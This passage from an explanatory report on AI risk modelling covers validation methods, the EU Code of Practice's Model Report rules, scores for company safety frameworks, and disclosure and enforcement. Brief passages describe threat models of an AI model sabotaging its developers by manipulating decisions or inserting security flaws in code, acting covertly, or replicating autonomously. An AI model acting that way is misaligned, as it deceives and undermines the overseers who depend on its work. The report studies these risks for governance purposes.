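The last input changes the result by a factor of 50, while the AI's skill at finding flaws changes it by a factor of less than three. A study of how quickly the utility repairs its software would therefore improve this estimate much more than further tests of the AI.

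Murray and colleagues measured how much the distribution of total damage in their nine models would change if they knew the true value of one factor. The four factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) contributed to the uncertainty to a similar extent, so better data on any one of them would leave most of it unresolved.

Workshop participants also proposed checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. If they do, the model is at least internally consistent. But a stable model can still be wrong, as with the four-step calculation that assumes independence, which gives 0.0625 every time.

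Partial validation tests one step of a risk model against new evidence. For example, researchers could give novice hackers an unrestricted AI model, measure how much better they perform, and compare the result with the risk model's estimate for that step. They need to make this comparison before they enter the trial result into the risk model, because an estimate based on the result will agree with it. A risk model that had relied on the median forecast for the novice biology trial would have been about five times too high at that step, and the trial result could have revealed the error without an epidemic.

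Jackson and colleagues recommend combining several such tests, adapting a method for validating Bayesian networks. Analysts would check whether the network's structure matches known attacks, whether it leaves out important variables, and whether its results agree with other evidence such as red-teaming. They would also check whether the network, given only earlier data, would have predicted incidents such as the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. The comparison with red-teaming is useful only if the red-teaming results were not used as inputs to the network. Hindsight can bias the last test, since people who know about an incident may add the node that predicts it.

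### Several models and one ranking

Workshop participants agreed most clearly that the field should expect to need several risk models instead of one. A model designed to show whether a risk exceeds a threshold may be unsuitable for choosing between safeguards, which requires more detail about how each one works. Using models with different assumptions also shows which assumptions matter. Analysts can have more confidence in a result when two of these models agree on it, and any disagreement shows them what to investigate.

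Agreement between risk models is weaker evidence when they share data or experts, for the same reason that simulating five experts with one language model adds little information beyond simulating one.

Jackson and colleagues cite weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of several models and gives more weight to those with a better record. If two models put the probability of a storm at 0.1 and 0.4 and the first has three times the weight of the second, the combined probability is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.175. Forecasters can set these weights because they find out every day whether their predictions were right. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so experts would have to set the weights by judgement.

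However, models that give different estimates of the risk may still support the same decision. The next table uses invented figures for the payment fraud.

| Safeguard | Yearly damage prevented, first model | Yearly damage prevented, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the payee back | $16m | $160m |
| Faster freezing of payments | $8m | $60m |
| Limits on voice imitation | $4m | $20m |

The second model's figures are 5 to 10 times as high, but both models rank the safeguards in the same order. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. If the two models differ only in the number of criminal groups, the benefit of every safeguard changes by the same factor, so the order stays the same. The order can still be wrong if an error affects one safeguard more than the others, for example because both analysts overestimate how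 often employees call back.

Even a reliable ranking does not show whether a safeguard is worth its cost. If the call-back rule costs companies $30m a year, it loses money under the first model and saves $130m under the second. A regulator deciding whether an AI model exceeds a fixed limit also needs the absolute figure.

The workshop left most of the practical questions open, including which type of model suits which risk, how often to revise a model, what standard of validation would justify using one without evidence from real outcomes, and whether general forecasters can replace specialists on technical questions. Participants doubted that greater detail is worthwhile when the data are poor, since it can give a false impression of accuracy. Several of the paper's authors had developed the methods it compares, so its conclusions reflect the views of people who already favour risk modelling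 more than those of people who criticise it.

Participants found the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attractive because it compares many independent models and publishes a common assessment. But its reports need consensus, and Jackson and colleagues note that this has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. AI companies would have a similar interest in low estimates of their products' risks. An assessment body could make such pressure easier to detect by publishing every model's result next to the agreed figure.

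## What counts as state-of-the-art analysis, and what developers publish

Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to model and estimate systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues define this standard in the Code's glossary, along with two related terms, but do not name any method that meets it:

- Best practice is what providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the methods that best assess and mitigate those risks.
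- The state of the art is the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and it "goes beyond best practice".
- An appropriate method, meaning one suitable and necessary for its purpose, may be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

A signatory can therefore fall short even if it does what its competitors do. If every provider estimated its risks in an informal meeting, that might become best practice, but it would still not be the state of the art.

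It is harder to say what would be enough. For cyber offence, the forefront of research plausibly includes the nine quantitative models of Murray and colleagues, although the team advises against relying on its exact numbers. For loss of control, a signatory could cite STPA, which produces no probabilities. The glossary does not specify who decides what counts as the forefront. Signatories make the first judgement, and must be able to justify their choice of method to the AI Office on request.

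There are good reasons to leave the method open. A rule written in 2025 that required Cybench would now require a test on which the best models already score near the maximum. The recitals also allow a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk, and recognise new methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The drawback is that a signatory cannot be sure in advance that its analysis will pass, and a regulator may find it hard to prove that an analysis falls short.

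Even a state-of-the-art method cannot make up for a poor choice of scenarios, which need only be "appropriate".

### What a Model Report must show

Signatories present their analysis to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and Measure 7.3 requires it to include the analysis supporting that justification. The table applies the main requirements to the water utility, assuming the provider accepts at most 0.1 outages a year.

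| Required content | Water utility example |
|---|---|
| Results of risk modelling | A group tries, gets past the safeguards, finds a flaw and causes an outage |
| Risk estimate and its justification | 0.06 outages a year, most of them lasting about a day |
| Assumptions and uncertainties about use | 20 groups try each year, although the number could be anywhere from 5 to 40 |
| Risk with safeguards, compared with the model's full ability | 0.06 outages a year with safeguards, 0.6 without |
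| Foreseeable conditions under which the justification fails | More than one group in six gets past the safeguards |

The provider relies heavily on its safeguards, which remove nine-tenths of the risk in this comparison. The last row comes from the same model, in which expected outages equal 0.6 times the share of groups that get past the safeguards. Expected outages therefore reach the limit of 0.1 when that share is one in six.

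A condition like this is useful because monitoring after release can show whether it has been met, and if it has, the signatory must update the report. However, the Code does not require a number, so a company could instead write that its justification would fail if "safeguards became materially less effective", which is too vague for anyone to say exactly when it had happened.

Under Measure 7.3, signatories must also report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, explain how they scored the tests and drew out the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples have a 67% chance of including a scoring error that affects one run in five, but only a 23% chance of including one that affects one run in 20. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

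Signatories normally send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. They may take up to 15 more business days if the Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they first send an interim version with the justification. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material. A public document with little detail therefore does not prove that the confidential report lacks detail too.

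### The lighter route for similar models

Signatories can skip part of this work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

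The new model must then pass the comparison of scenarios, benchmark scores and other features described earlier, separately for each risk. A small model trained mainly on code might count as similarly safe for biological weapons but need a full assessment for cyber offence. If the model qualifies, the signatory does not need outside evaluations for that risk and does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report.

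The date rule is generous, since a model released in early 2025 can serve as a reference even though nobody assessed it under the Code. It helps little at the frontier, because a leading model in 2026 will usually score higher than one from early 2025. It mainly helps companies that release smaller or cheaper models.

Small increases that add up are a more serious concern. Suppose each new model scores 2% higher than its reference and then becomes the reference for the next. After 10 releases, the score has risen by 22%. Signatories may disregard a gain only if it is minor and does not materially increase the risk, and they must leave a safety margin for measurement errors. But the appendix does not explicitly require them to compare the tenth model with the first, which would be the simplest way to detect the cumulative increase.

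If a later discovery undermines the reference, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

### How twelve published frameworks score

A safety framework sets out how a company will assess and manage its risks. In an assessment first released in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0 to 100%, where 25% means the framework partly addresses the criterion with limited information.

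| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% |

On risk modelling, which is part of risk identification, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%. The other 10 companies scored between 4% and 29%. Stelling and colleagues single out as the leading practice xAI's account, in five concrete steps, of how somebody might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. None of the 12 companies published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms in words, and NVIDIA has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability",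 but neither applies its ratings to scenarios.

The combined scores in the last row are what a company would get by adopting the best existing answer to every criterion. Its overall score would be triple the median, but it would score only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation. Doing better there would require methods that aren't in any company's existing answers.

These scores measure what companies promise in writing, which can differ from what they do. For instance, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers normally report them. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gives Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%.

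The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, and they derived their criteria from a framework led by one of them, Siméon Campos. A company that doubts the value of numerical risk limits will score badly however carefully it manages its risks. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The paper gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

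### One risk at each of three developers

The assessment covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which introduced regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. These reports go further than a framework because they contain conclusions about existing systems. The table compares Anthropic's treatment of one risk with passages that Stelling and colleagues analyse from OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

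| | Anthropic: sabotage by its own models | OpenAI: AI that speeds up its own improvement | Google DeepMind: theft of a highly capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Eight named pathways | A capability threshold, without a causal pathway to harm | A thief uses the model to build more powerful ones, and society struggles to adapt |
| Evidence tied to a step | Tests of the model's behaviour and of its ability to act covertly | Speed of progress between generations of models | The model's capability determines how strong security should be |
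| Severity | Catastrophic | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | "Severe harm", without a definition |
| Probability | None stated with the rating | None stated | None stated |
| Format | A rating in words | Two capability tiers, "High" and "Critical" | A critical capability level |

OpenAI's threshold is unusually precise. It is met if a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace continues for several months. An outsider with OpenAI's records could check whether this had happened. But the threshold concerns the speed of research, and OpenAI does not say how likely severe harm would be at that speed.

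Google DeepMind links the danger of theft to levels of security defined by RAND. This helps to explain why a more capable model needs better protection, but it does not show how much risk the protection leaves. For misalignment, where a model's goals differ from those its developers intended, the company describes its capability levels as "exploratory" and sets no criteria for acceptable risk. (Its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, discussed earlier, is a separate document.)

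Anthropic's account of sabotage is the most developed of the three. Its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 considers a model that powerful organisations use heavily, for example to write critical code. The model might use its access to manipulate decisions or insert security flaws. It could do so because it pursues dangerous goals, either persistently or only in some situations, or because it makes an innocent mistake where the stakes are high. Anthropic's first company-wide Risk Report, published in February 2026, lists the eight pathways in its contents.

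### What "very low" and "low" mean

Anthropic rated the overall risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability with the rating, so a reader can't tell whether that means one in 1,000 or one in a million, or over what period.

Later documents show that one label can cover different levels of risk. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports on the model's tests and safeguards, rates the alignment risk "very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The risk has risen without changing category, and readers don't know by how much. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the rating in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low". A number beside the rating would have let readers see whether the correction changed the estimate or only the label.

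The July card for Claude Opus 5 concludes that the model poses very low alignment risk by comparing it with Fable 5. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, that Fable 5 poses very low alignment risk, and that tests of Opus 5 found no new concerning properties. This argument resembles the Code's route for similarly safe models and has the same weakness, since any error in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

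On 14 August, Anthropic published a new Risk Report and raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to an article carried by Webull, the company said its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but that it chose the more cautious rating because it was less certain. Disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations contributed to the change. Anthropic refers to the same uncertainty in its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

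Uncertainty can reasonably raise a risk estimate. Suppose an analyst puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, then learns something that makes 0.1% and 1.9% equally likely. The average is now 1%, ten times the original figure, even though 0.1% is still as likely as 1.9%. Readers could see this in a published range, but they can't tell from a change from "very low" to "low" whether the most likely value has moved or only the worst case.

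*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that Anthropic formalises the misalignment threat model in its August 2026 risk report, but treats automated research and chemical and biological weapons less formally. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the ratings for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons both stay at "low". Anthropic is less confident in the rating for automated research because its best task-based tests have saturated, and the rating for novel chemical and biological weapons carries substantial uncertainty.

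Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block dangerous help with known biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these classifiers did not run on the contractors' chats for 11 months, until April 2026. A gap like this can greatly affect a risk estimate. If a filter screens 90% of dangerous requests and lets through 5% of those, the total share that gets through is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 14.5%, nearly three times the 5% that tests of the filter would suggest.

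The August report has no chapter or rating for cyber offence, although concerns about it influenced much of the document. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic should cover them anyway. Anthropic publishes cyber test results, and its September card describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the strongest models for cyber tasks it has released. The results cover what the models can do but don't include an estimate of the resulting harm.

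Omitting cyber offence would be a clear gap under the Code, because it is one of the four risks every signatory must analyse. But the Risk Reports follow Anthropic's own policy, and the company has a separate compliance framework. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from the August report what Anthropic has told the AI Office.

### METR's example of an adherent framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company's commitments under the Code could look like. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer and warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code. For cyber offence, the draft contains most of the necessary parts:

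1. A measurable tier: the model solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.
2. Scenarios, including an attack on several electrical substations that cuts power to major population centres for more than a week.
3. Safeguards for that tier, such as identity checks for users who want advanced hacking help, and security that would stop most thieves from stealing the weights.
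4. A forecast of when the company's models will pass their current tier, with a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile.

METR leaves the forecast in its draft blank and gives the damage in its scenarios as "$X billion". It cautions that benchmark scores do not translate clearly into real-world harm. A company that copied the draft would still have to do the hardest part, which is estimating how much a model at the eight-hour tier would change the probability of a week-long power cut.

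If a company modelled the power cut scenario step by step and estimated a yearly probability of 0.2% without its model and 0.5% with it, the Model Report could give both figures, their ranges and the most important assumptions. METR also cites an example of a limit that a company could compare its total risk with: no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

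The tiers need regular revision, since a company whose models already meet the eight-hour standard would have to add a harder one. METR leaves the tier for harmful manipulation empty, which is reasonable because few accepted measures exist for it.

### Reasons for publishing little

Developers give several reasons for withholding parts of their analysis. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) explains that the company removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold a detailed pathway to a biological weapon, but a much weaker reason to withhold the final estimate, since an attacker learns almost nothing useful from a yearly probability of 0.5%.

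Developers can let outsiders review material they withhold from the public for commercial reasons. Anthropic gave all the redacted text in the pilot report to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of the February report, drew on five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. External reviews are not automatic, and Mowshowitz notes that the trust that can request one for the August report had not done so.

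GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) describes the Risk Reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. An outside reviewer can reduce this weakness, but only for the sections and evidence the company provides.

Immature methods can also lead developers to leave out a risk. Cohere excludes self-replicating and autonomous AI from its framework because it considers research on the likelihood of such harm too limited. This is a fair argument against a precise estimate, but leaving the risk out in effect treats it as zero. Cohere could instead have published a wide range or described what evidence would change its mind.

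Companies may also fear being held to what they write. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can create legal liability, but regard this as part of the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. They found that xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds that were dropped from the final version of August 2025. By then, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

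None of these reasons justifies withholding the analysis from the AI Office. Signatories must give the Office an unredacted Model Report, except where national security law requires redactions.

### Enforcement in Europe and the American state laws

The Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let it demand information, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

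The power to demand information matters most for risk analysis, because the Commission can use it to obtain the records behind a rating. A signatory that has rated a risk "low" should be able to produce the scenarios, evidence and reasoning that led to that rating. The Commission will still have to decide, with little help from the glossary, whether the reasoning was state of the art.

California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1m per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

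The deadlines for reporting incidents differ too. Signatories of the Code must send a first report within two days if their model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California generally allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, and New York 72 hours.

Neither state law prescribes a method of risk modelling or requires a numerical probability. California's penalty could discourage detail, because a developer can more easily argue that it kept a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a promise to keep successful attacks on them below 1%.
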